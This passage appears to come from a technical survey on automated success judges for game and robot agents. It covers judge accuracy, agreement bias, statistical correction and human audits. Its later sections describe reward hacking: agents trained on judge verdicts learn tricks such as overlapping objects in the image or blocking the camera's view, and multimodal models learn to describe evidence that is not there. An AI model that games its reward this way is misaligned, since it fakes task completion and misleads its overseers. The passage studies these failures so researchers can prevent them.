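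How well a prompted judge works depends heavily on the model. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo did no better than chance in the Playhouse. Newer general-purpose models did much better in *FailBench* and in Bang and colleagues' simulated homes, so a prompted judge is now a practical option in scenes like those. However, the tests differ too much to show a steady trend.

### The Gemini judge in SIMA 2

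The judge in *SIMA 2* is the most general of those used in commercial games. Gemini receives the instruction and a video of the agent's attempt, but has no access to the game's internal state. It follows a rubric to score the attempt from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50, based on how well the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions.

Combining completion and directness in one score can let a failed attempt pass and even outscore a successful one. Suppose the task is to collect wood, the pass mark is 50, and a rubric gives up to 60 points for completion and 40 for directness. An agent that walks straight to a tree, chops at it and stops just before any wood drops might get 30 points for completion and 40 for directness. Another that collects the wood after a long detour might get 60 for completion and none for directness. Both pass, but the first scores higher. A rubric can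 prevent this by keeping incomplete attempts below 50 points. *SIMA 2* doesn't say how its rubric combines the two, and the prompt is not in the paper or its appendices.

The SIMA 2 team tuned its judge's prompt on a small set of human preferences. This helps the judge rank attempts as people do, but it doesn't determine the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and the judge gives two successful attempts 80 and 60 points and a failed one 40. If every score were halved, the ranking would stay the same and match human preferences equally well, but all three attempts would fail.

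The project's pass-or-fail ratings would be a better basis for choosing the threshold, but the team mentions only preference pairs when describing how it tuned the rubric.

A prompt can also fit a small set of examples too closely. Suppose researchers try ten prompts on 40 pairs, and each prompt would agree with people 75% of the time in the long run. If the prompts make independent errors, the best of the ten will typically agree with people on about 85% of those pairs by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new pairs would give a fairer estimate.

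*SIMA 2* reports no figure for the judge's agreement with people, either on the pairs used for tuning or on other episodes. The team also had the judge score recordings of experienced players. Those scores give a reference point for the agent's scores, but they don't show how often the judge passes failed attempts.

### Automatic evaluation in MCU

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft benchmark and reports its judge's agreement with people. The published version, from 2025, has 3,452 basic tasks, such as mining stone, that can be combined into longer ones. The judge, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, works in three steps.

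1. GPT-4o receives the description of the task and writes scoring criteria for it, before any attempt is judged.
2. A program takes one frame in every 30 from the video of the attempt.
3. GPT-4o receives the frames and the criteria, identifies evidence in the video, explains its assessment and gives a rating.

GPT-4o rates six aspects of each attempt: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. Each rating has five levels, from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o did less well when they asked for scores without task-specific criteria, though their published comparison doesn't include scores obtained that way.

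To test the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 trajectories of agents and people attempting 60 tasks, and had 20 expert players assess them. In one test, the players watched two attempts at the same task and chose the better one, or said the two were tied or both bad. For the 236 pairs in which the players chose a winner, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o gave that attempt the higher score.

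The 91.5% that the paper describes as agreement with human ratings is the average of six F1 scores, one for each aspect. The scores range from 84.0 for task progress to 100 for creativity. Task progress is the closest of the six aspects to success, so its score is more relevant to a success detector than the average.

Both figures also exclude the pairs people found hardest to separate. Draws were common in the 2022 BASALT competition, and excluding them could make a judge look considerably better. Pairs in which both attempts were bad matter especially for success detection, because the judge should fail both, and this test doesn't show whether it would.

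Zheng and colleagues also split the task-progress result by task type and ran the same test with MineCLIP and two openly available models. The figures are F1 scores.

| Type of task | MineCLIP | MiniCPM | JarvisVLA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11 | 65 | 73 | 100 |
| Building | 45 | 43 | 62 | 85 |
| Crafting | 44 | 80 | 73 | 62 |
| Mining | 73 | 59 | 84 | 73 |
| Exploration | 0 | 53 | 65 | 100 |
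| Average | 34.6 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP averaged 34.6, although it had scored above 97 on all four tasks in its first test. The two results are compatible because it is much easier to tell whether a video shows a portal than to decide which of two players made more progress when both players' videos may show the same objects.

GPT-4o did worst at crafting. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail, which is plausible because crafting uses a menu of small icons. But MiniCPM scored 80 on the same tasks, so the detail can't be the whole explanation. The sample is also small. If the 236 pairs were spread evenly across the types of task, each type had about 47, so a few different verdicts would noticeably change its score.

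In a second test, players rated single attempts on the same five-level scale as GPT-4o. For task progress, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the players' was 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two human raters. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. GPT-4o's ratings therefore tracked human ratings almost as closely as another person's did. But ratings can correlate well with people's and still be consistently too high, so this test doesn't establish a pass mark either.

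Task progress also gives credit for partial success, which makes a high score hard to interpret. On five navigation tasks, VPT (BC), an agent that receives no instructions, averaged 0.75, while STEVE-I, which receives text instructions, averaged 0.73. An agent can probably complete much of a task such as finding a forest just by exploring as it usually does. VPT (BC) serves as a baseline, like the language-blind agents in the Playhouse and No Man's Sky, and compared with it, STEVE-I's score shows no benefit from understanding the instruction on these tasks.

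The main practical advantage of an automatic judge is its lower cost. On a set of 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found that the automatic judge was 8.1 times as cost-effective as human raters and 4.8 times as fast.

### Frames, comparisons, reasoning and state

The four judges differ in several ways that could affect their accuracy.

| Judge | Visual input | Basis for the score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
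| CLIP in the Playhouse (Baumli and colleagues) | Current observation | Similarity compared with other instructions | Pass or fail at each step |
| MineCLIP (Fan and colleagues) | 16 frames at a time | Similarity compared with other prompts | Average score for the episode |
| Gemini (*SIMA 2*) | Video of the attempt | One rubric for all tasks | 0 to 100 |
| GPT-4o (Zheng and colleagues) | One frame in 30 | Criteria written for each task | Six ratings from 0 to 1 |

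With more frames, the judge is less likely to miss a brief event, but each verdict takes more computation. If MCU's videos have one frame for each of Minecraft's 20 game steps per second, the judge receives a frame every 1.5 seconds. That is enough to follow a wall being built, but the judge could easily miss a pillow touching a candle for half a second. One compromise would be to find the likely moment of contact in widely spaced frames and then give the judge every frame around it.

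Comparing two attempts directly may reveal small differences that separate scores miss, especially on a scale with only five levels. However, comparing every pair in a large collection takes many more model calls. For 100 attempts, it takes 4,950 calls, while scoring each attempt separately takes 100. MCU avoids the extra calls by scoring each attempt separately and then comparing the scores. Separate scores are also more useful for deciding which attempts to keep as training data, because a comparison shows which attempt is better but not whether either succeeded.

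The order in which a model writes its answer also matters. These models generate text from beginning to end, so a verdict written first can't draw on the explanation that follows. MCU's judge writes its evidence first, which gives it a chance to check each criterion before scoring. The evidence may be wrong, but a person can compare it with the video. For example, if the judge writes that the pillow touched the candle just before the agent turned away, a reviewer can check that moment.

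When a model gives a one-word answer, researchers can set a threshold on the probability it assigns to "yes", as *VLAW* did. This lets them directly control the balance between false passes and missed successes, whereas a rubric score of 50 doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

Information from the simulator, such as the action log in Bang and colleagues' household tests, can resolve what is unclear from images alone. Commercial games rarely provide such a log, and key presses show only what the agent tried to do.

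The agent's messages are less reliable evidence. SIMA 2 can say it has found a campfire, and a judge given this message with the video may accept the claim without checking the images. The judge does need to see the agent's reply to assess its answer to a question such as "what colour is the candle?" For a physical task, leaving out the agent's messages makes the judge rely on the video.

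## Where automated judges and people disagree

An automated judge and a human rater may disagree because the judge misread the video, because they follow different rules, or because the instruction is so vague that two people would also disagree about it. A better model or more frames can reduce misreadings but can't resolve the other two kinds of disagreement. An overall agreement figure combines all three, so it gives little guidance on how to improve a judge.

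### Causes of disagreement

Navasardyan and colleagues informally read a small share of the errors in *FailBench*, mostly from the model Gemma-4-31B-it. They found that the automated judges mostly caught failures involving the wrong object or colour, but mostly missed physical failures, such as a slipped grasp. The reading was too limited to give an error rate for either kind. The judges also had trouble with relations between objects. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at its mouth, but the model passed the attempt without answering.

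Judges also mistake attempts for completed tasks. Gemma marked a task as complete when the robot had carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway. In another video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model described the apple in its explanation as clearly visible inside the bowl.

That video is one of 30 staged kitchen failures, so any pass in the set is a false positive. The false positive rate was 27% for Gemma, 47% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini 3 Flash. The set is too small to rank the three reliably. In a separate run with settings chosen to limit randomness, Gemini passed 13 of the 30 videos instead of 18.

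Sometimes the judge lacks the evidence it needs, because an event fell between two sampled frames or happened off screen, and it may pass an attempt that it can't verify. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the data company Scale AI that graded an office document from its extracted text, without the charts. The model marked items about the charts as correct while stating that it could not verify their data. A judge can also pass an attempt when camera views conflict. In one *FailBench* attempt, some grapes seem to be in the robot's gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table. The judge received all three views and passed the attempt.

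When an agent succeeds at a task and then undoes it, the verdict depends on which moment is judged. Suppose an agent puts a ball on the bed and then knocks it off. The any-clip rule of Du and colleagues would pass the episode if the model recognised the ball on the bed, but their first-and-last-clip rule would fail it. Annotators for the Standardised Test Suite would pass it because they mark the first moment of success, but a person who later found the ball on the floor might not.

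Judges and raters may also have different instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues told SIMA's raters to fail agents that did irrelevant things first. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) told models to judge whether the agent had completed the task and not to worry about efficiency. A model that followed this prompt would disagree with SIMA's raters about an agent that fought a boar before collecting wood. Experimenters can remove much of this disagreement by giving people and models the same rules.

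When raters disagree about whether an agent followed a vague instruction, the way experimenters combine their ratings affects how accurate the judge appears. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses the majority label and counts ties as failures. If two raters each independently pass borderline episodes half the time, only a quarter of those episodes will be labeled successes. A judge that also passed half of them would look too lenient.

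Benchmarks can hide this problem by leaving out borderline episodes. Some of *FailBench*'s sources include attempts that people had rated "suboptimal" or nearly complete, which Navasardyan and colleagues excluded. This makes the labels cleaner, but a judge in everyday use will encounter such attempts, so it will probably agree with people less often than it does on the benchmark.

### An illustration: "gather wood"

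The following table shows how four judges might respond to "gather wood" in a survival game like Valheim. The verdicts are illustrative, not measured. They assume that:

- the rater follows SIMA's rule about irrelevant actions
- the OCR check passes the episode at the first pick-up message containing "wood"
- the state predicate requires more of the item "wood" in the inventory at the end than at the start
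- the VLM judge receives about one frame per second and a prompt that asks only whether the agent gathered wood.

| Behaviour | Rater | OCR check | State predicate | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers core wood, a separate item in the game | Probably pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Chops at a tree but leaves before it falls | Fail | Fail | Fail | May pass |
| Picks up one log between two sampled frames | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |
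| Gathers wood, then drops all of it | Probably fail | Pass | Fail | Uncertain |
| Fights a boar, then gathers wood | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Takes wood from a chest | Raters split | Depends on the game's messages | Pass | Uncertain |

The three automated judges agree with each other about the agent that fights a boar, but the rater disagrees with them. Agreement among automated judges is therefore weak evidence that they match people, especially when none of them tests for something people care about. The rater's verdict also depends on the project's rules, and a user who only wanted the wood might not mind the fight with the boar.

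### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to rate an agent's behavior favorably, which they call agreement bias. The models' misreadings are therefore more likely to pass a failure than to fail a success, which makes them a bigger problem than evenly split errors would be.

One of their experiments used a simulated robot arm, which had to insert an L-shaped hook into a base and then hang a tool on it. Every 20 time steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash received images of the scene and classed the attempt as a success, a failure or still in progress. If Gemini classed it as a failure, the arm replanned its next movements. Each set-up had 50 attempts.

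| Set-up | At least one part done | Both parts done |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 68% | 24% |
| Ordinary judge | 78% | 16% |
| Judge with self-grounded verification | 72% | 32% |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the ordinary judge's poor result on the full task to agreement bias, because that judge triggered fewer new plans than the modified one. This explanation is plausible, but the three percentages for the full task represent 12, 8 and 16 successes, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment also measures how well the arm performed, not how often the verdicts were right.

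Self-grounded verification splits the judgement into two steps. For the robot, the model first uses the task description and the initial image to predict how the scene should look by now. It then compares this prediction with the current image. The prediction is meant to set a standard before the agent's behaviour can influence it. When the researchers asked for the standard and the verdict in one response, accuracy fell because the model tended to fit the standard to what the agent had done.

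The stronger evidence comes from about 1,300 attempts at computer tasks, such as shopping on simulated websites and using desktop programs. The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, according to scripted checks. Andrade and colleagues tested 14 judges with and without self-grounded verification (SGV), and five of those judges appear below.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | TPR with SGV | FPR with SGV |
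|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 49% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% | 22% | 85% | 13% |

All 14 judges wrongly passed at least 22% of failures. The best judges made this mistake much less often than the worst, and newer models may do better. SGV reduced false passes for every judge, though it usually also made them miss a few successes. Some of these misses are debatable. In one, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of some kind bought the first search result. The script passed it, but the judge with SGV failed it because the agent had never checked that the item was the cheapest.

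Repeating the question barely helped. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an FPR of 53% when it answered once and 52% when the researchers took the most common of eight answers. A single answer was right slightly less than half the time on failed attempts, so a majority vote could do little to correct the errors. Offering a third option, "partial success", which counted as a failure, helped more. The FPR was 64% without this option, while the TPR was 90% with or without it.

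Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It lowered Gemini's FPR in these tests, but in *FailBench*, Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Harder videos may have prompted more reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the mistakes.

The bias was also worse for attempts by stronger agents, perhaps because their failures look more like successes. When a weak agent clicks the same broken link until time runs out, a judge can easily tell that it failed. A judge tested mainly on weak agents can therefore appear more accurate than it would be on stronger ones.

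### Benchmarks with simulated video

Web pages are very different from three-dimensional worlds, but the simulated robot videos in *FailBench* are closer. They come from two sources, each with 150 successes and 150 failures, and the simulator's own success condition determines the labels.

| Judge | RoboMeterSim | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 83% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 72% |
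| GPT-4o | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 79% |

These are balanced accuracies, which don't show the TPR and FPR separately. A score of 82% could mean a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 18%, or a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 34%.

Gemma's written reasoning often defaulted to success unless there was proof of failure, which fits agreement bias. But the failure detector ViFailback-8B, like RoboFAC-7B, marked almost everything as a failure. Experimenters therefore need to measure both false positives and false negatives rather than assume that a judge is too lenient.

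The judges ranked in almost the same order on simulated and real video, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This suggests that simulated tests are useful for choosing a judge, although scores were slightly higher and closer together in simulation. The judges often made different mistakes, but combining them helped little. A majority vote among the three strongest scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much.

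Cropping the video gave mixed results. Gemini received four frames and the instruction, chose the part of the scene that would show whether the task had succeeded, and then judged video cropped to that area. Its balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on SimplerEnv, where the important object is often small, but fell from 86% to 84% on RoboMeterSim. Across all sources, cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong.

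All of these attempts involve robot arms, so the results may not carry over to an agent that walks through a house or a game. MCU covers more varied behaviour, but it reports agreement as F1 scores and correlations, which don't give a true positive rate or a false positive rate for success.

### How errors change a measured success rate

A judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% makes a true success rate of 10% look like 22% (0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 90%). An experimenter who knows the error rates can work backwards:

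true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.22 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15) = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The formula requires the judge's error rates for the specific agent being evaluated. In the following example, the judge recognises both agents' successes equally well, but it mistakes Agent B's failures for successes more often than Agent A's.

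| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 35% |
| TPR | 85% | 85% |
| FPR | 10% | 25% |
| Measured success rate | 40% | 46% |
| Corrected with the agent's own error rates | 40% | 35% |
| Corrected with Agent A's error rates | 40% | 48% |

The uncorrected results put the wrong agent ahead by six points. Applying Agent A's error rates to both agents widens this false lead to eight points, because the correction divides it by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), here 0.75. A less accurate judge would have a smaller TPR − FPR, which would widen the lead further.

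A judge's error rates can be similar across agents on one set of tasks and very different on another, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The study compared two language models' answers to exam questions, so its judges assessed text, not video. On mathematics questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. On biology questions, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Applying one model's error rates to both in a biology comparison produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

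In 100 attempts by Agent A, the judge misses six successes and passes six failures. The measured success rate is exactly right only because these errors cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes a judge that made 24 errors but misstated the overall rate by only four percentage points, because many of the errors offset each other. Such a judge may be good enough to estimate a success rate but a poor choice for deciding which episodes to keep.

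### Auditing a judge with a human sample

Running a judge on every episode can be cheap. Chen puts the cost of RoboJev at about $0.19 per thousand verdicts, excluding the costs of video processing and running a service. Human raters cost much more, so they usually rate only a random sample of the episodes the judge has scored. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR.

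When successes are rare, a sample of human ratings can leave the judge's error rates uncertain. Suppose people rate 200 episodes from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. They find 20 successes, of which the judge passed 17, and 180 failures, of which it passed 27. The estimated TPR is 85%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The estimated FPR is 15%, with a plausible range of 11% to 21%. If the measured success rate is 22% and the TPR is 85%, an FPR of 11% gives a corrected success rate of about 15%, while an FPR of 21% gives less than 2%.

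The raters' own verdicts give a better answer. They passed 20 of 200 episodes, which puts the true rate between about 7% and 15% without using the judge at all. To gain something from the judge, the experimenter can combine the two. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the human success rate in the sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other episodes − judge's rate in sample)

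Here λ controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Suppose the judge passes 22% of the sample but 25% of a very large collection of other episodes. The sample then probably contains slightly too few successes. With this judge, the best λ is about 0.37, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 11%. The judge's verdicts improve the precision about as much as rating another 70 episodes. This improvement is useful, but smaller than one might expect from a judge that is right 85% of the time.

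In Fiedler's simulations, this method held up much better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was inaccurate. The correction is still useful when new ratings are too expensive and a large, representative set of older ones exists, according to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026). That paper corrected two sets of results separately, but 48 human-rated examples per set were too few for a precise figure. The paper also warns that a perfect record in a small sample doesn't prove the judge is perfect. A judge with a TPR of 60% would pass all five of five successes about 8% of the time.

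Very small samples can produce impossible results. In the study of recommendation systems, one error rate was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

Each agent needs its own sample of human ratings, because its failures may be more or less convincing to the judge than another agent's. An agent that has been trained further also needs a new sample, because it may fail in new ways. Experimenters can reasonably reuse old ratings only after checking that the judge's error rates are similar for both agents, and that check requires ratings of each.

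Random samples may contain few near misses, so it also helps to test a judge on deliberately constructed failures. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 scripted checks for office tasks, and all the checks gave full marks to correct reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the answers to 38 tasks. None of the 38 checks failed the altered answer, and 25 still gave it full marks. For the candle task, an experimenter could record a pillow stopping just short of the candle. Such tests reveal weaknesses, but they don't measure an agent's FPR, because the agent may rarely fail that way.

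Experimenters should also run the judge more than once on some episodes, because a judge whose scores vary for the same episode can't consistently match people's judgments. Shi and colleagues gave a model three identical copies of one piece of work, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

### When the human label is wrong

An audit normally counts every disagreement as the judge's error, which is unfair when the reference label is wrong. Andrade and colleagues found that the original scripted checks for their web tasks produced many wrong labels. The scripts passed only 58% of the attempts that people had rated as successes. Measured against those scripts, a judge that always agreed with the people would have had an apparent FPR of about 15%. Before testing their judges, the researchers corrected the scripts, which then passed 92% of the successes.

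Human raters also mark some real successes as failures, as the review of the Standardised Test Suite found. The opposite error, passing a real failure, has an especially large effect when successes are rare. If raters pass 90% of real successes and 5% of real failures, then in 1,000 episodes with 100 successes they pass 90 successes and 45 failures. The judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% passes about 77 of those successes but only about 7 of those failures, so its TPR appears to be 62% when measured against the raters' labels.

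Correcting the judge's results with these apparent rates gives a success rate of 13.5%, the share of episodes the raters passed, instead of the true 10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that experimenters can recover the true figures if they know the raters' error rates. Here, applying the same correction to the raters' pass rate gives (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 10%.

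However, this method recovers the judge's own TPR and FPR only if the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, given the true outcome. That may be true of careless mistakes, but not when the same misleading view leads both the judge and the raters to the same wrong answer. Their agreement then makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

Raters may also lean towards the judge if they know its verdict. In the study of recommendation systems, the raters' form showed the verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Hiding the verdict avoids this problem and has no drawbacks.

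If a reviewer looks for rater errors only in the episodes where the judge and the rater disagree, each error found raises the judge's measured accuracy, but episodes that both got wrong go undetected. The reviewer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the episodes where they agree, without knowing which group each episode comes from.

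## How a judge's errors become something the agent learns

Training on a judge's verdicts changes the episodes an agent produces, so the judge's error rates measured before training may no longer apply. How much these rates shift depends on whether the agent imitates the episodes that pass (filtered behavioural cloning) or receives the verdicts as reward (reinforcement learning).

### Filtering for imitation

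If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 85% of the successes and 15% of the failures, about 61% of the episodes the agent then imitates are failures.

That share depends heavily on how often the agent already succeeds. If the agent succeeded half the time, only 15% of the episodes the same judge passed would be failures.

Even the poor dataset is an improvement, because an agent that reproduced its mix of successes and failures exactly would succeed 39% of the time instead of 10%. The experimenter could then collect new attempts, filter them and train again. Each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by TPR/FPR, here about 5.7, so the success rate would reach 78% after the second round and 95% after the third. Real agents don't copy their training data this exactly, but the calculation shows that a mediocre judge can be good enough for training if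 it is equally likely to pass every kind of failure.

Suppose instead that 5 of every 100 attempts use a trick that the judge passes 95% of the time, such as holding the pillow in front of the candle so that the two overlap in the image. The judge passes other failures about 10% of the time, so its overall FPR is still 15%.

| Agent | Real successes | Trick | Other failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
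| Before filtering | 10% | 5% | 85% | 22% |
| After one round | 39% | 22% | 40% | 57% |
| After three rounds | 58% | 41% | 1% | 88% |
| After seven rounds | 48% | 52% | 0% | 90% |

The agent improves for three rounds. After that, almost all the remaining failures are tricks, which the judge passes slightly more often than real successes. Each further round therefore makes the agent worse, even as the pass rate keeps rising slowly. Filtering only once would avoid most of this damage.

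### Expected reward

In reinforcement learning, the average reward per episode equals the pass rate that the judge reports:

expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s

where s is the true success rate. Training now pushes the agent to increase this number.

If the judge has the same error rates for every behaviour, a strategy that succeeds with probability s has an expected reward of 0.15 + 0.7s, so the strategy that succeeds most often has the highest expected reward. The errors only weaken the signal, which slows learning. Distinguishing a strategy that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time would take about three times as many attempts as with a perfect judge, because the gap in average reward shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 and the verdicts are noisier.

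When the FPR depends on the behaviour, the judge's errors can change which strategy earns more reward. An honest strategy that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 on average. A strategy that never succeeds but that the judge wrongly passes 80% of the time earns 0.80, so training will favour it. The honest strategy would have to succeed about 93% of the time to earn as much.

A perfect agent gets an average reward of only 0.85, because the judge misses 15% of successes. If a trick that fools the judge passes more than 85% of the time, it earns more reward than any strategy that actually does the task. A lower true positive rate (TPR) therefore slows learning and also makes it easier for a trick to earn more than doing the task.

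### Why training finds these behaviours

An agent can exploit a judge without any information about it. Early in training, this depends on how often the agent happens to do something that the judge passes.

Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, an untrained agent touches the candle with the pillow once and holds the pillow in front of the candle without touching it (an overlap) 20 times. If the judge passes 85% of real touches and 80% of overlaps, the agent receives on average 16 rewards for overlaps and 0.85 for touches. Training then makes overlaps more common, which earns them more reward. The agent may stop trying anything else before it has had enough real successes to learn from. This is judge exploitation, in which training strengthens a behaviour because the judge passes it, even though the agent hasn't carried out the instruction.

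Measuring the judge before training gives little warning of how often it will err afterward. Overlaps make up 2% of the untrained agent's failures, so a human audit of 200 failures would contain about four. If the judge's overall false positive rate is 15%, it would wrongly pass about 30 of the 200, including only about three overlaps. If training raises overlaps to 90% of failures, the false positive rate rises to about 73%.

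A more accurate judge can be a worse source of reward. For example, one judge might pass 15% of every kind of failure, while another always passes one rare kind, which makes up 2% of failures, and rejects all the others. If both have a TPR of 85%, the second has the higher balanced accuracy, 91.5% against 85%, but it is the only one an agent can exploit.

For this reason, some researchers measure errors on the trained model as well. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tracks the gap between the training reward and an oracle's score, along with the rate of newly rewarded failures. Depending on the reward, models learned to refuse questions regardless of the image, to describe visual evidence that wasn't there, or to fill templates with keywords. Using larger models and using rewards that took account of the answer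 reduced these behaviours but didn't eliminate them.

### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. This fooled the evaluators because a flat image gave little indication of depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

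The model had learned the preferences people expressed, so a more accurate copy of their judgement would have made the same mistake. Better evidence solved the problem. It should also help when a pillow passes in front of a candle, where a second camera might be more useful than a larger model.

Scripted rewards can fail even when they have full access to the simulator's state. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress. At each time step, the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for holding that brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for having stacked it.

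While designing these rewards, the researchers saw the agent flip the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. For example, if a program measures the height of the brick's underside, turning the brick upside down raises that point without lifting the brick.

In another failure, the agent held the brick and didn't stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose 100 time steps remain, and holding the brick until the end earns a total reward of 25. Trying to stack it might mean 10 steps with no reward, followed by 90 steps at 1 each if the attempt works and nothing if it doesn't. Under those assumptions, trying to stack earns more on average only if it works more than 28% of the time, and early in training attempts usually fail. The check correctly detected that the arm was holding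 the brick, but the agent should not have kept receiving a reward for it.

Popov and colleagues eventually trained an arm that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that the arm could learn from the stacking reward alone if practice episodes started at random points along a successful attempt, because it often started close enough to success to reach it. The arm then has no partial rewards to exploit, and the change doesn't make the check miss any successes. However, this method requires a person or an already trained agent that can do the task, and a simulator or robot that can return to those points.

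### False passes and missed successes compared

Whether false passes do more harm than missed successes is partly an empirical question. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using three games with sparse rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to take a key and escape from a room. In Minigrid, a simple grid world, it has to visit objects in sequence. The third game, Crafter, is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

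The agents received each game's rare reward, plus a judge's reward for following an expert's written walkthrough. The researchers fine-tuned similarity models like CLIP on expert play to serve as judges. One of these judges, Pixl2R, scores only the current frame. The scores below measure how consistently agents completed each game's subtasks.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
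|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Modified Pixl2R | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Modified Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agents did worse with Pixl2R than without it. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which is unrelated to the instructions, was much more helpful. Adding a second judge, which compares the instruction with changes over the trajectory, also didn't help.

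Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to false passes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received reward across large areas of the room and for falling off cliffs. The judges also gave high scores when the researchers reversed a trajectory, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two subtasks or removed one. In Minigrid, the judge also often missed real successes, perhaps because Minigrid's abstract shapes look unlike the model's original training images.

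To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers replaced the learned judge with a perfect one and added errors to it. One version failed to reward some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of some wrong locations. Agents trained with the second version did worse.

The comparison is uneven because the error percentage refers to subgoals in one version and to the whole map in the other. In a map with 1,000 locations, a 10% error rate would place false rewards at 100 locations, while removing 10% of ten subgoals would take away only one reward. The result supports the claim that scattered false rewards are harmful, but it doesn't show how the harm from one false reward compares with the harm from one missing reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false passes, and that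 rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

They also offer a theoretical explanation, which treats the judge's reward as an estimate of a state's value. That value is lower the farther the state is from the goal. If each step multiplies value by 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth about 0.37. If the judge wrongly passes a subtask that the agent will have to redo, so that the goal seems only 20 steps away, the state seems to be worth about 0.82. The proof uses an upper limit on how far the agent's performance can fall short of the best possible. Cautious estimates keep part of that limit small, but a single overestimate can break the condition this depends on. A missed success only makes a state look worse than it is. The proof concerns a worst case, though, and doesn't predict how quickly a particular agent will learn.

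### Stricter thresholds and stricter prompts

The modified Pixl2R in the table uses a reward that Huang and colleagues call BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It makes two changes. The first is to pay a single reward when the similarity score exceeds a high threshold, instead of paying repeatedly as the score accumulates. The second is to pay less for instructions that the judge passes very often:

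reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the score reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

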